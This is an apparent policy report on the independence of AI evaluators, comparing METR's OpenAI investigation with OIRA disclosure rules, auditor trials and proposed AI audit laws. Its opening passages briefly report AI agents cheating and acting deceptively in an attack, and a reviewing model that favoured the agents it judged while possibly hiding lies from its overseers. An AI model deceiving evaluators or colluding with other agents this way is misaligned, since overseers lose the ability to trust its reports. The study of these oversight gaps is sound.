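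This is influence in the sense used for OIRA, since by METR's own account the text would have been somewhat different without the relationship. It need not be improper. METR had to consider the public's interest in future investigations as well as its own access, and OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone to have this influence. Readers can't judge how much changed. Haeder and Yackee could compare an agency's draft with the published rule, but nobody outside METR, Redwood and OpenAI can compare METR's private report with the public one.

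METR also relied on OpenAI for its tools. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on this model. METR found that the model's reviews often favored the agent being reviewed. One review did not state explicitly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

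Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, criticized the terms in a letter to Altman on September 9, citing a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated them and allowed data from only a single week. METR's account partly supports the report. The official period was 18 days, but almost everything METR read came from one week. However, OpenAI, which had planned a single two-day visit, invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data, and METR called the company very forthcoming.

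After METR's report, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had given METR any data about it. If the researchers are right about June, at least some of this activity predated the period that OpenAI allowed METR to examine.

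METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its report. Anthropic gave it employee-like access seven weeks later, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November. This counts against the prediction that a developer will punish an evaluator for reporting bad news. But senators and newspapers were watching by then, so dropping METR would have looked bad. A developer could more easily drop an evaluator that few people had heard of.

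### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after the report, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI said in a statement on October 9 that an investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

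The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no more details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

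The two accounts could both be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have shared something he wasn't allowed to share. OpenAI could also have applied a real policy more strictly to people whose views it found inconvenient. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Only Korbak has tied his own dismissal to METR, so even if he is right, METR may have had nothing to do with the other two dismissals.

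The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. A company that gives evaluators access does need enforceable rules about what its staff may tell them. But METR relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand how the company had put its data together. An employee who has seen a colleague fired, and doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, will probably tell the next evaluator less. The fired researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on employees, as reported by Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An evaluator would have trouble measuring that effect because it can't know what employees have decided not to say.

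### Evaluations that leave no trace

Suppose two developers can each show five honest, reassuring reports from outside evaluators. One arranged only those five evaluations, while the other arranged twelve, cut five short when the early results looked bad, and refused permission to publish two more. Anyone who had only the reports would think the developers had equally good records.

Readers can't tell from published findings whether developers have captured their evaluators, because a developer can avoid a bad report by never offering the evaluation, leaving out the dangerous part, or letting the agreement lapse. Even when a developer allows an adverse report, like METR's, readers can't tell how many others it prevented.

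Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Outsiders often can't tell from public information "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". The paper's many coauthors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who have worked under such agreements, though not every coauthor endorses every claim.

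In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, one developer said that it preferred not to disclose who its outside evaluators were. The developer may have good security reasons for this, but if it dropped an evaluator after a bad result, outsiders would not know whom to ask about it.

The problem is worse than the gaps in OIRA's meeting log, because researchers know which rules OIRA reviewed and can count those without meetings. No equivalent list exists of the models developers have built, and some of the most capable, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack, are research models that their developers never meant to release.

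Outsiders can more easily spot an evaluation that a developer has narrowed than one it never offered, provided the evaluator is allowed to describe the terms. METR published its seven questions and the topics it had to leave out, so Blumenthal and others could ask about what was missing. The absence of an evaluation can also have an innocent explanation, such as a delayed model or an evaluator with too few staff, so an outsider who noticed it would still have to find out the reason.

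### Better tests and closer ties

METR's three visits show how much more evaluators can learn with closer access. On the first two, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This was a fairer sample of what the agents were doing, since many had used the board without attacking anyone. The extra time also let the investigators correct a basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the cheating.

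Deeper access to a model helps similarly. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers who could manipulate a model's internal workings found harmful behavior that they had missed entirely when they only asked the model questions. An evaluator who is present during training may also spot a problem months before the model is ready for release, while it is still cheaper for the company to fix.

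The argument against giving an evaluator this much access is that it then has more to lose. It may hire people and build tools for one company's systems, and it will learn secrets it can never publish. Its staff will also work every day with the people whose work they are judging. Livermore and Revesz thought that distance from any one industry protected OIRA, and an embedded evaluator lacks that distance.

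Keeping evaluators at a distance wouldn't make them much more independent. METR spent only six days at OpenAI and took no fee, yet concern about future access still affected its editing. A developer can end a two-day visit as easily as a permanent posting, and it can insist on approving the report in either case. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) similarly treats independence as a property more of the arrangement than of the evaluator. It considers who controls the model and the computing power, how long access lasts, and whether participants can publish their results and repeat the tests. For Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents, it found no public record of how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

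On that view, the best arrangement for the public would combine deep access with terms that the developer can't change after seeing a bad result. This would remove much of the pressure that METR described. It wouldn't stop evaluators from gradually adopting their hosts' perspective, and an evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for five years has far more opportunity to do so than one who visits for six days.

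## Disclosure rules: what was kept, ignored and repealed

No law requires METR to show how its report changed after OpenAI reviewed it. US agencies have had a similar duty since 1993, under Clinton's Executive Order 12866. An agency must show the public how its rule changed during OIRA's review, and OIRA must disclose who met with it about the rule. OIRA has kept its meeting log fairly well, but agencies' records of changes have been patchy, and OIRA has rejected nearly every proposal to improve them.

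### What the order requires

While OIRA is reviewing the river rule, the White House order requires it to keep a public log of each substantive meeting or call with someone outside the executive branch, including the date, the names of those involved and the subject. It must also note any written material an outsider sends and forward it to the EPA within ten working days. If someone asks the president or vice president to settle a dispute over the rule, the log must show who asked and when. Once the EPA publishes the rule, OIRA must release all the documents the two offices exchanged during the review.

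The EPA's duties begin at publication, when it must release the draft and analysis it sent to OIRA, identify the substantive changes made since then "in a complete, clear, and simple manner", and identify the changes OIRA suggested.

If everyone complied, a reader could learn that the utilities met with OIRA on March 3 and handed over a cost estimate, that OIRA asked for a looser cap on March 10, and that the published rule contained one. This would establish the order of events, which we would need to know in the cargo pilots' case, though it wouldn't prove that the meeting mattered.

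The log doesn't cover conversations within the government. A White House aide can press OIRA for a change without appearing in the log, even if a company asked the aide to do so. Nobody can sue over a missing record, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

### A better meeting log

The log has improved over time. After GAO's 2003 study, OIRA added the visitors' affiliations and sometimes the clients they represented. In April 2014 it made the log searchable, and by early 2016 it also listed upcoming meetings, as Shelanski (2016), then head of OIRA, told a House committee. The search initially covered only meetings after April 1, 2014, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' article *OIRA Actually Makes Searching for Secret Meetings Easier* (2014).

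OIRA also does more than the order requires. The order requires only a note that a visitor submitted a document, but OIRA posts the document itself. It also lets visitors add material for up to 24 hours after a meeting and records the names of people who confirm a meeting but don't attend. In its 2009 follow-up, GAO found ten logged meetings on seven of the twelve rules it examined. Three of the meetings took place before the agency had formally submitted its draft, when the order arguably did not require OIRA to log them.

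The log has had gaps, such as the manganese meeting. Its main weakness is that it doesn't record what anyone said. The visitors' documents help, but a group that brings none, like the Social Security judges' union, leaves little more than a list of names. GAO could not tell whether the ten meetings had influenced OIRA, because OIRA doesn't have to disclose their substance.

### A patchy record of changes

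GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (1998), an early check on the agencies' side, covered 122 proposed and final rules from four agencies. The agencies had fully documented the changes made during review for about 26% of these rules and partly documented them for about 30%. GAO found no public record of changes for the other 44%, but some of those rules may not have changed, and the order doesn't require an agency to say so. The share of changed rules with complete records was therefore between about 26%, if all of those rules changed, and 46%, if none did. Records of what OIRA in particular had suggested were complete for about 24% of the 122 rules.

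GAO proposed a solution that would take little work. For each rule, the agency would file one document that either listed the changes or stated that there were none, so an empty file would always mean a missing record. OIRA's administrator refused, saying that OMB's role did not include advising agencies on general matters of administrative practice. This is a weak reason, because the order requires agencies to disclose the changes, and OMB often advises agencies on their procedures. In 2025, for example, OIRA sent them several pages on when they could skip public comment.

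GAO tried again in 2003 with eight recommendations. OMB accepted the one about visitors' affiliations but disagreed with the rest, saying that GAO had not shown a need for more openness. Some of the rejected proposals would have solved problems that researchers still have:

- OIRA would have separated rules that it had substantively changed from rules that changed for other reasons, so that a deleted comma no longer counted the same as a looser cap.
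- Agencies would have recorded changes from informal reviews, which take place before the official submission and which OIRA considers potentially its most influential stage.
- OIRA would have reconsidered its policy of disclosing only the documents exchanged by branch chiefs and more senior staff. Most exchanges are between agency staff and the desk officers below them.
- OIRA or the agency would have explained why a rule was withdrawn from review.

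The Center for Progressive Reform later complained that unexplained withdrawals also remove rules from OIRA's statistics on how long reviews take. A rule that spent two years at OIRA and was then withdrawn would not raise the average review time.

The agencies had improved by 2009, when every agency GAO examined had some documentation of OIRA's reviews. For two of the 12 rules, though, GAO relied solely on officials' statements that nothing substantive had changed. The documents were also often hard to find. When GAO searched the government's central website for the rules' files, it found all four from the Transportation Department but only one of four from the EPA and one of four from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Officials also disagreed about what they had to record, and one office counted a change as substantive only if it altered the binding text.

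The worst gaps were in the records of who had asked for a change. GAO classified OIRA's suggested changes to four of the rules as significant, and to another four as smaller but still material, mostly new explanations. Agencies identified the source of the changes in the public record for all four rules with smaller changes, but for none of the four with significant ones. If the size of the changes had no bearing on whether agencies named the source, this split would happen by chance about once in 70 times.

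With only eight rules, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since a new sentence in the preamble may come from a single email, while a change to the binding text can go through several offices until nobody is sure who proposed it. The FDA's file on its dietary supplements rule contained 62 marked-up documents. OIRA's review of that rule cut the time companies had to keep samples from three years to two, but a reader of the file could not have learned that OIRA had asked for the change.

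An EPA drinking water rule shows what we lose without this record. The draft required repeat monitoring from water systems with more than four monitoring locations, but the threshold rose to eight after OIRA's review. Outsiders had met with OIRA about the rule. The log lists the meeting and the file includes the change, but no public record shows whether the meeting led to the change.

GAO then made four more recommendations about documenting changes. OMB said they had merit but did not act on them, and GAO eventually closed all four as not implemented. Including one from 1998, GAO had made 13 recommendations on disclosing OMB's reviews, and OMB had accepted one, although several repeated earlier recommendations.

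In 2016 GAO testified that OMB had adopted nine of 25 recommendations on transparency in rulemaking. That is less progress than it appears, because most of the nine probably concerned agencies' reviews of their existing rules. Seven of the 25 were about those reviews, and GAO had already credited the administration with addressing all seven. GAO also said that year that OIRA had been helping agencies meet their disclosure duties, but of 109 rules in a 2014 study, 72% came with no explanation of why they counted as significant enough for OIRA to review.

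The meeting log did much better than the record of changes because one office keeps it and visitors supply most of the information when they ask for a meeting. Visitors would also notice if their own meeting were missing. The record of changes depends on dozens of agency offices, and an outsider who never saw the draft can't tell that something is missing. That record also reveals disagreements within the administration, and the agency that writes it will need OIRA's approval for its next rule. An OIRA official told GAO that OIRA did not check agencies' compliance rule by rule.

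### The reform of 2023 and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14094 of April 2023 addressed meetings but not the record of changes. OIRA received 38 written comments on its plans and issued final guidance that December.

The guidance gave some priority to newcomers, meaning people or organizations that had not taken part in a 12866 meeting in the past three years. OIRA applied this test to the party with an interest in the rule, so a fishing group new to the process would still qualify if it hired a law firm that met with OIRA every week. But newcomers would get earlier slots only when OIRA had more requests than it could handle, which it described as exceedingly rare. The priority therefore did little for groups that didn't know a draft had arrived. OIRA's mobile app, which can alert users when a rule comes in for review, was probably more useful to them.

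OIRA also said it would generally give each requester only one meeting per review, but it did not treat a coalition and its members as duplicates. If 40 utilities belonged to one trade association, the utilities and the association could in principle hold 41 meetings on the river rule. OIRA had a fair reason for this, since members of a coalition or a union can have different interests, but it meant the limit did little to restrain a well-organized industry.

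The changes to the data were the most useful for researchers. Lobbyists and law firms would have to name the person or organization they represented, which had been voluntary. OIRA also planned to release the log in a machine-readable format, so researchers could analyze thousands of entries without copying them by hand.

OIRA dropped or rejected several other ideas. It had considered asking requesters whether they were a business, a union or a nonprofit, and whether they were lobbyists, but decided it couldn't sort them consistently. It declined to collect conflict-of-interest disclosures because of legal questions and cost, and declined to record meetings because of limited server space and other resources. When someone suggested that OIRA publish written summaries of how it had resolved the issues in a rule, it replied that the agencies' preambles already explained their rules. But GAO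 had found that most rules didn't mention whether OIRA's review had changed them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda listed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). The guidance had been in place for 13 months, too short to show whether newcomers were getting more meetings. OIRA can voluntarily keep any of its practices, but no presidential order now directs it to seek out newcomers or publish better data. The older duties survived because Trump did not rescind Clinton's order, as Gibson Dunn's *Regulatory Reform in the Trump Administration* notes.

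### Fourteen days to get a meeting

In October 2025, OIRA's memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, cut review times to 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of facially unlawful rules. These limits are presumptive, so OIRA can still take longer over complex or heavily contested rules. A repeal doesn't take effect automatically if OIRA misses its deadline.

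The memorandum's main provisions leave less time for outside meetings, though they set no rule on them. A review of fourteen calendar days contains only ten working days, the same time OIRA has to forward a visitor's documents to the agency. OIRA could comply with Clinton's order and still deliver a group's evidence on the day the review ended.

These meetings also matter more than usual because OIRA encourages agencies to repeal facially unlawful rules without public comment, under a legal exception for cases where comment would be unnecessary or against the public interest. When an agency does this, outsiders lose the normal way to object beforehand, and a half-hour call with OIRA may be their only formal opportunity. Some of the legal scholars and regulatory experts who responded to the memorandum seriously question whether skipping comment is lawful or wise, according to The Regulatory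 Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025).

OIRA argues that an agency can't keep an unlawful rule whatever commenters say, so waiting for comments only prolongs the harm. This is persuasive when a court has already struck down the rule. But OIRA describes those cases as a small part of what it wants, and asks agencies to act on their own view that a rule is unlawful if they have a "reasonably good chance" of winning in court. If the agency had waited for comments, a lawyer for the other side might have changed its mind.

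*New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes OIRA's review of a proposed EPA action on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. OIRA finished in well under 90 days and canceled several meetings that groups had already requested. The firm doesn't show that the memorandum caused this, and OIRA has always canceled meetings when a review ends. Shorter reviews should make cancellations more common, though, and Potter's figures from Trump's first year suggest that they will affect nonprofits more on repeals than on other rules, because repeals bring nonprofits to OIRA.

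The memorandum also invites agencies to hold "early and substantive discussions" with OIRA about deregulation. If officials settle the text in those discussions, there may be little left to decide in the official review. The order's disclosure duties mostly begin at the official submission, so the public record would show a quick review and few changes.

### Did disclosure change who attends?

Nobody kept a public log before 1993, so we can't compare attendance before and after disclosure. In the years after the log went online, people from industry made up about two-thirds of the visitors, so publishing it did not produce a balance between industry and other visitors.

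The public log of meetings didn't deter visitors either. The Center for Progressive Reform counted 1,080 meetings between October 2001 and June 2011, about two a week. Shelanski reported nearly 900 in the two years to March 2016, almost nine a week, when the log had just become searchable. The increase may have nothing to do with the log, since agencies may have been writing more contested rules. But if the log had embarrassed companies, we would expect them to have visited less often.

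The list of upcoming meetings is more likely to have changed who attended. A fishing group that sees three utilities scheduled to discuss a river rule next week can ask for its own meeting. Researchers could test this by checking whether OIRA heard from both sides on more rules after it began posting the list.

The European Union's experience is similar. Since late 2014, European Commissioners, their private offices and the heads of the Commission's departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. In 2025 the Commission extended the duty to all its managers and added a requirement for minutes, which OIRA has never had. But the entries list officials' meetings in general rather than meetings about a particular draft, so researchers would find it harder to match them with changes in a text. The 2014 rules also withhold the names of individual lobbyists unless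 they consent to publication, so researchers can count the meetings but not the people who attended. After a decade of publication, business still held most of the meetings with Commissioners' offices.

In both places, disclosure has mainly made the imbalance measurable. The Center's count, Potter's comparison and most other research on OIRA's visitors would have been impossible without the log. Disclosure also gave Biden's officials a reason to try to widen access, but their reform depended on the president's support and lasted less than two years.

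### A contact log for an AI safety institute

The design below is a proposal original to this report, and its entries are invented. It adapts OIRA's log for a body such as UK AISI or the American center, neither of which publishes anything comparable.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and type of contact | March 4, video call |
| People present and whom they represent | Two testers from the institute; a researcher and a lawyer from the developer |
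| Model and test | Model A (its real name follows at release), cyberattack test |
| Stage | Draft report |
| Who asked for the contact | The developer |
| Access given, refused or withdrawn | Ten working days with a version without safeguards; request for training records refused |
| Documents received | The developer's own test results, 12 pages |
| Changes requested, with reasons | Delete one paragraph (security); replace "most" with "some" (accuracy) |
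| The institute's answer | Accepted both |
| Contact with other government offices | A White House office asked for a week's delay |

Some of these fields depart from OIRA's practice. The log would include other government offices because officials halted the American center's reports, and a copy of OIRA's log would have missed them. It would record the stage because, if Libgober is right about timing, early contacts matter most. The institute would open an entry when it first asked for access, so the log would still show an evaluation that was refused or abandoned.

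Testers and developers may exchange hundreds of messages about passwords and software faults. Logging each one would waste a small staff's time and make the important entries hard to find. The institute could instead summarize routine technical support once a week and separately log anything about the choice of tests, the amount of access or the wording of a report.

The institute could also copy Haeder and Yackee's text comparison. It would save three versions of each report:

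1. The draft before the developer sees it.
2. The draft after the institute has dealt with the developer's comments.
3. The published report, after any changes by other government offices.

Comparing the first two versions would show what changed during the developer's review, and comparing the last two would show what changed afterward. To keep anyone from later altering a version unnoticed, the institute could publish a digital fingerprint of each one on the day it was saved. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and an altered file would produce a different code.

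As at OIRA, the percentage of changed text would be a poor guide to how much the changes mattered. If a 10,000-word draft reported that testers got past the model's safeguards in "most" attempts, changing "most" to "some" would alter 0.01% of the text but make the safeguards look more effective. A clearer description of the testing software might alter 5% without affecting the findings. Someone would have to read each change and note whether it made the model look safer, more dangerous or neither.

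Even then, changes that favored the developer wouldn't prove bias, because they might all be valid corrections. But suppose the first draft contains ten mistakes that make the model look too dangerous and ten that make it look too safe. If the developer points out only the first ten, every correction is right, yet the published report is more slanted than the draft because all its remaining mistakes make the model look too safe. The institute could have another tester, who has had no contact with the developer, search for those mistakes.

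The comparison would also need a baseline, which Haeder and Yackee lacked. An institute can test downloadable models, such as some of DeepSeek's, without involving the developer. Reports on those models would show how much a report changes through ordinary editing.

### What would have to stay secret

For security reasons, the institute would have to withhold working attacks on a model's safeguards, instructions for making weapons and anything from classified tests. It would also have to withhold many of its test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its next model to answer them. Trade secrecy would cover a model's size and design, its training methods and its release plans.

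The timing of an entry can reveal information even when these details are removed from the text. UK AISI's early plan reserved a third round of testing for models with a big jump in ability. If only three developers had models under test, their rivals would learn from an entry for a third round that one of the three had made such a jump. The institute would therefore have to delay some whole entries, perhaps until the developer released the model, or for up to a year if it never did. The EU's rules similarly let officials leave a meeting unpublished when disclosing it could harm commercial interests or public security.

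Most of the log could still become public eventually. An entry could report that the developer asked for 14 changes and cited security for six, and that the institute accepted five of those six, without revealing the content of the changes. Somebody outside the institute would need to be able to read the full entries, or "security" would become the reason for every deletion. In the United States, that could be GAO or a congressional committee with the right clearances.

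OIRA's experience suggests that an AI safety institute would keep up its list of meetings but that its record of changes to reports would become less complete over time. GAO's 1998 proposal would help, because if the institute had to file a statement for every report, even when nothing had changed, people would notice a missing one.

Developers could also respond to a log by sharing less, so an institute that depends on voluntary access might have to drop some of these fields to get that access. It should drop the records of refused access and requested changes last, because an outsider can't reconstruct either from the published report.

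## Structural safeguards: who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A contact log could show that a developer asked for gentler wording, but it would not remove the evaluator's reasons to agree. Structural safeguards are meant to do that, for instance by having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence that this can work comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

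### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose about half for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

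1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor couldn't win repeat business by being lenient.
2. A central pool paid the auditors.
3. The fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered proper measurements and a modest profit.
4. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.

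In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit, as we would expect if they were choosing numbers that passed. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors.

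Emissions from the plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from a regulator that now knew their emissions.

We can't tell from the trial which component was responsible for the results, because every plant in the new system got all four. Repeat checks alone might have frightened auditors into honesty, even with the plants still paying them. The fixed fee might have mattered most if plants had been paying too little for anyone to take real measurements. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of paying for accuracy either, because by the second year auditors had also learned that the repeat checks were real.

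After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often doubted that a client would survive. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so inspection seems to help even when the client still pays the auditor. But countries that refused inspectors may have had laxer auditing for other reasons.

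Repeat checks would carry over to AI only for findings that a second person can measure. An evaluator's opinion that a developer manages its risks "adequately" is hard to check this way. But a second team could check a claim that testers got past a model's safeguards in 40 of 1,000 attempts, if the developer kept that version of the model and gave the team the same access.

Random assignment could work even with few evaluators. If three are qualified and an official randomly picks one for each developer every year, each evaluator has a one-in-three chance of getting a particular developer next time, whatever the evaluator wrote in its last report. All three would need the skills and security arrangements to test every developer's models, which would be hard for a small nonprofit. The fall in pollution seen in Gujarat is less likely to have a parallel in AI, because the regulator there could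 punish plants and most AI safety institutes can't punish developers.

### When bond issuers started paying

A natural experiment in finance comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

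While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain the rise, because the comparison uses Moody's rating of the same bond. S&P also raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. A general change in S&P's methods at around the same time would not obviously produce that pattern.

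The study doesn't show that S&P's earlier, lower ratings were more accurate. Issuers were already paying Moody's, so a comparison with its ratings can reveal a change at S&P but not the correct grade. The result also rests on one agency's switch half a century ago. Still, it fits the evidence from Gujarat well, and it suggests that an evaluator can become more generous without a bribe if it hopes for more work from the same client.

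Kalkar and colleagues blame the same model for part of the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that didn't get a top rating for a package of mortgages could take it to another agency, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. This is a reason to worry about who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays, because a developer that can pick from five evaluators doesn't need to influence any of them if one is already lenient.

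### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

Aviation regulators have gone further. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing selected, employed and paid the people who did this for its aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented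 the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They probably faced stronger pressure than a rating agency does, because angering Boeing could end their careers, while an agency that loses one client still has others.

We can't estimate from one disaster how much delegation raises the risk of a crash. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and flying became much safer over the same period. FAA managers, who were not on Boeing's payroll, were also at fault, since the committee found that they had sided with Boeing over the agency's own technical experts. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee doing delegated work and banned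 interference with that work. Accenture's staff at Anthropic have more protection than Boeing's inspectors had, because Accenture can move them to another client.

### What the AI laws require

Several American states and members of Congress want outside bodies to check AI developers. Their proposals differ considerably on the questions that mattered in Gujarat, such as who chooses and pays those bodies.

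| | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who publishes the findings? | Who can revoke a license? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment; nobody has to get one | The assessed company may | No rule | The Government Operations Agency can end a designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer may | The developer, with redactions | Nobody; auditors need no license |
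| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer may | The developer, with redactions | Nobody; auditors need no license |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | The developer, from licensed organizations | Not specified | The developer, with redactions | The Commerce Department |

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), regulates evaluators and leaves developers free to ignore them. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. A designated organization can charge the company it assesses a market rate but can't accept payment that depends on the result. Every year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature,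 but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any model.

The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. An earlier version would have protected developers that met an approved organization's standards from some lawsuits, but the signed version does not. A court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also published, incorrectly describes the bill as having failed.

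Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to get an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest." The developer can pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

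The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover topics such as cybersecurity and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. If a company set them very high and followed its plan exactly, an honest auditor would have to report that it had complied.

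The developer also controls the report after the audit. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The law exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to hold some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one. If officials can't see what the developer removed, they will have trouble judging whether it was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment.

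Connecticut's law sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organizations and a policy institute must evaluate the program, according to an official summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies can volunteer their AI systems for checks and use a favorable result as supporting evidence in civil cases, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. According to AI Frontiers, companies would typically select and pay their verifier. The department could learn more by assigning the approved organizations at random to some of the volunteers and comparing the reports. With at most five organizations, the comparison would be rough, but nobody has yet run such a comparison for AI.

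### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than any of the state laws. Members of both parties introduced it in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

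Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough and report at least every six months. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to judge the plan's quality. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that the bill leaves detailed technical standards to specialists instead of fixing them in law.

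The bill contains safeguards that the state laws lack. The organization must send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't formally edit it before the government sees it. The organization must also describe any limits on its access, and officials can challenge an overbroad redaction. GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the organizations were independent of the industry.

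The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest any of these texts comes to Gujarat's repeat checks. But the bill doesn't require the extra assessments to be random or done by a different organization, and an evaluator that repeats its own test is unlikely to expose faults in its earlier findings.

The rules for revoking licenses would give evaluators a reason to report problems. The department would have to revoke an organization's license if a model the organization had verified turned out not to meet the bill's safety standard, unless the organization had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make.

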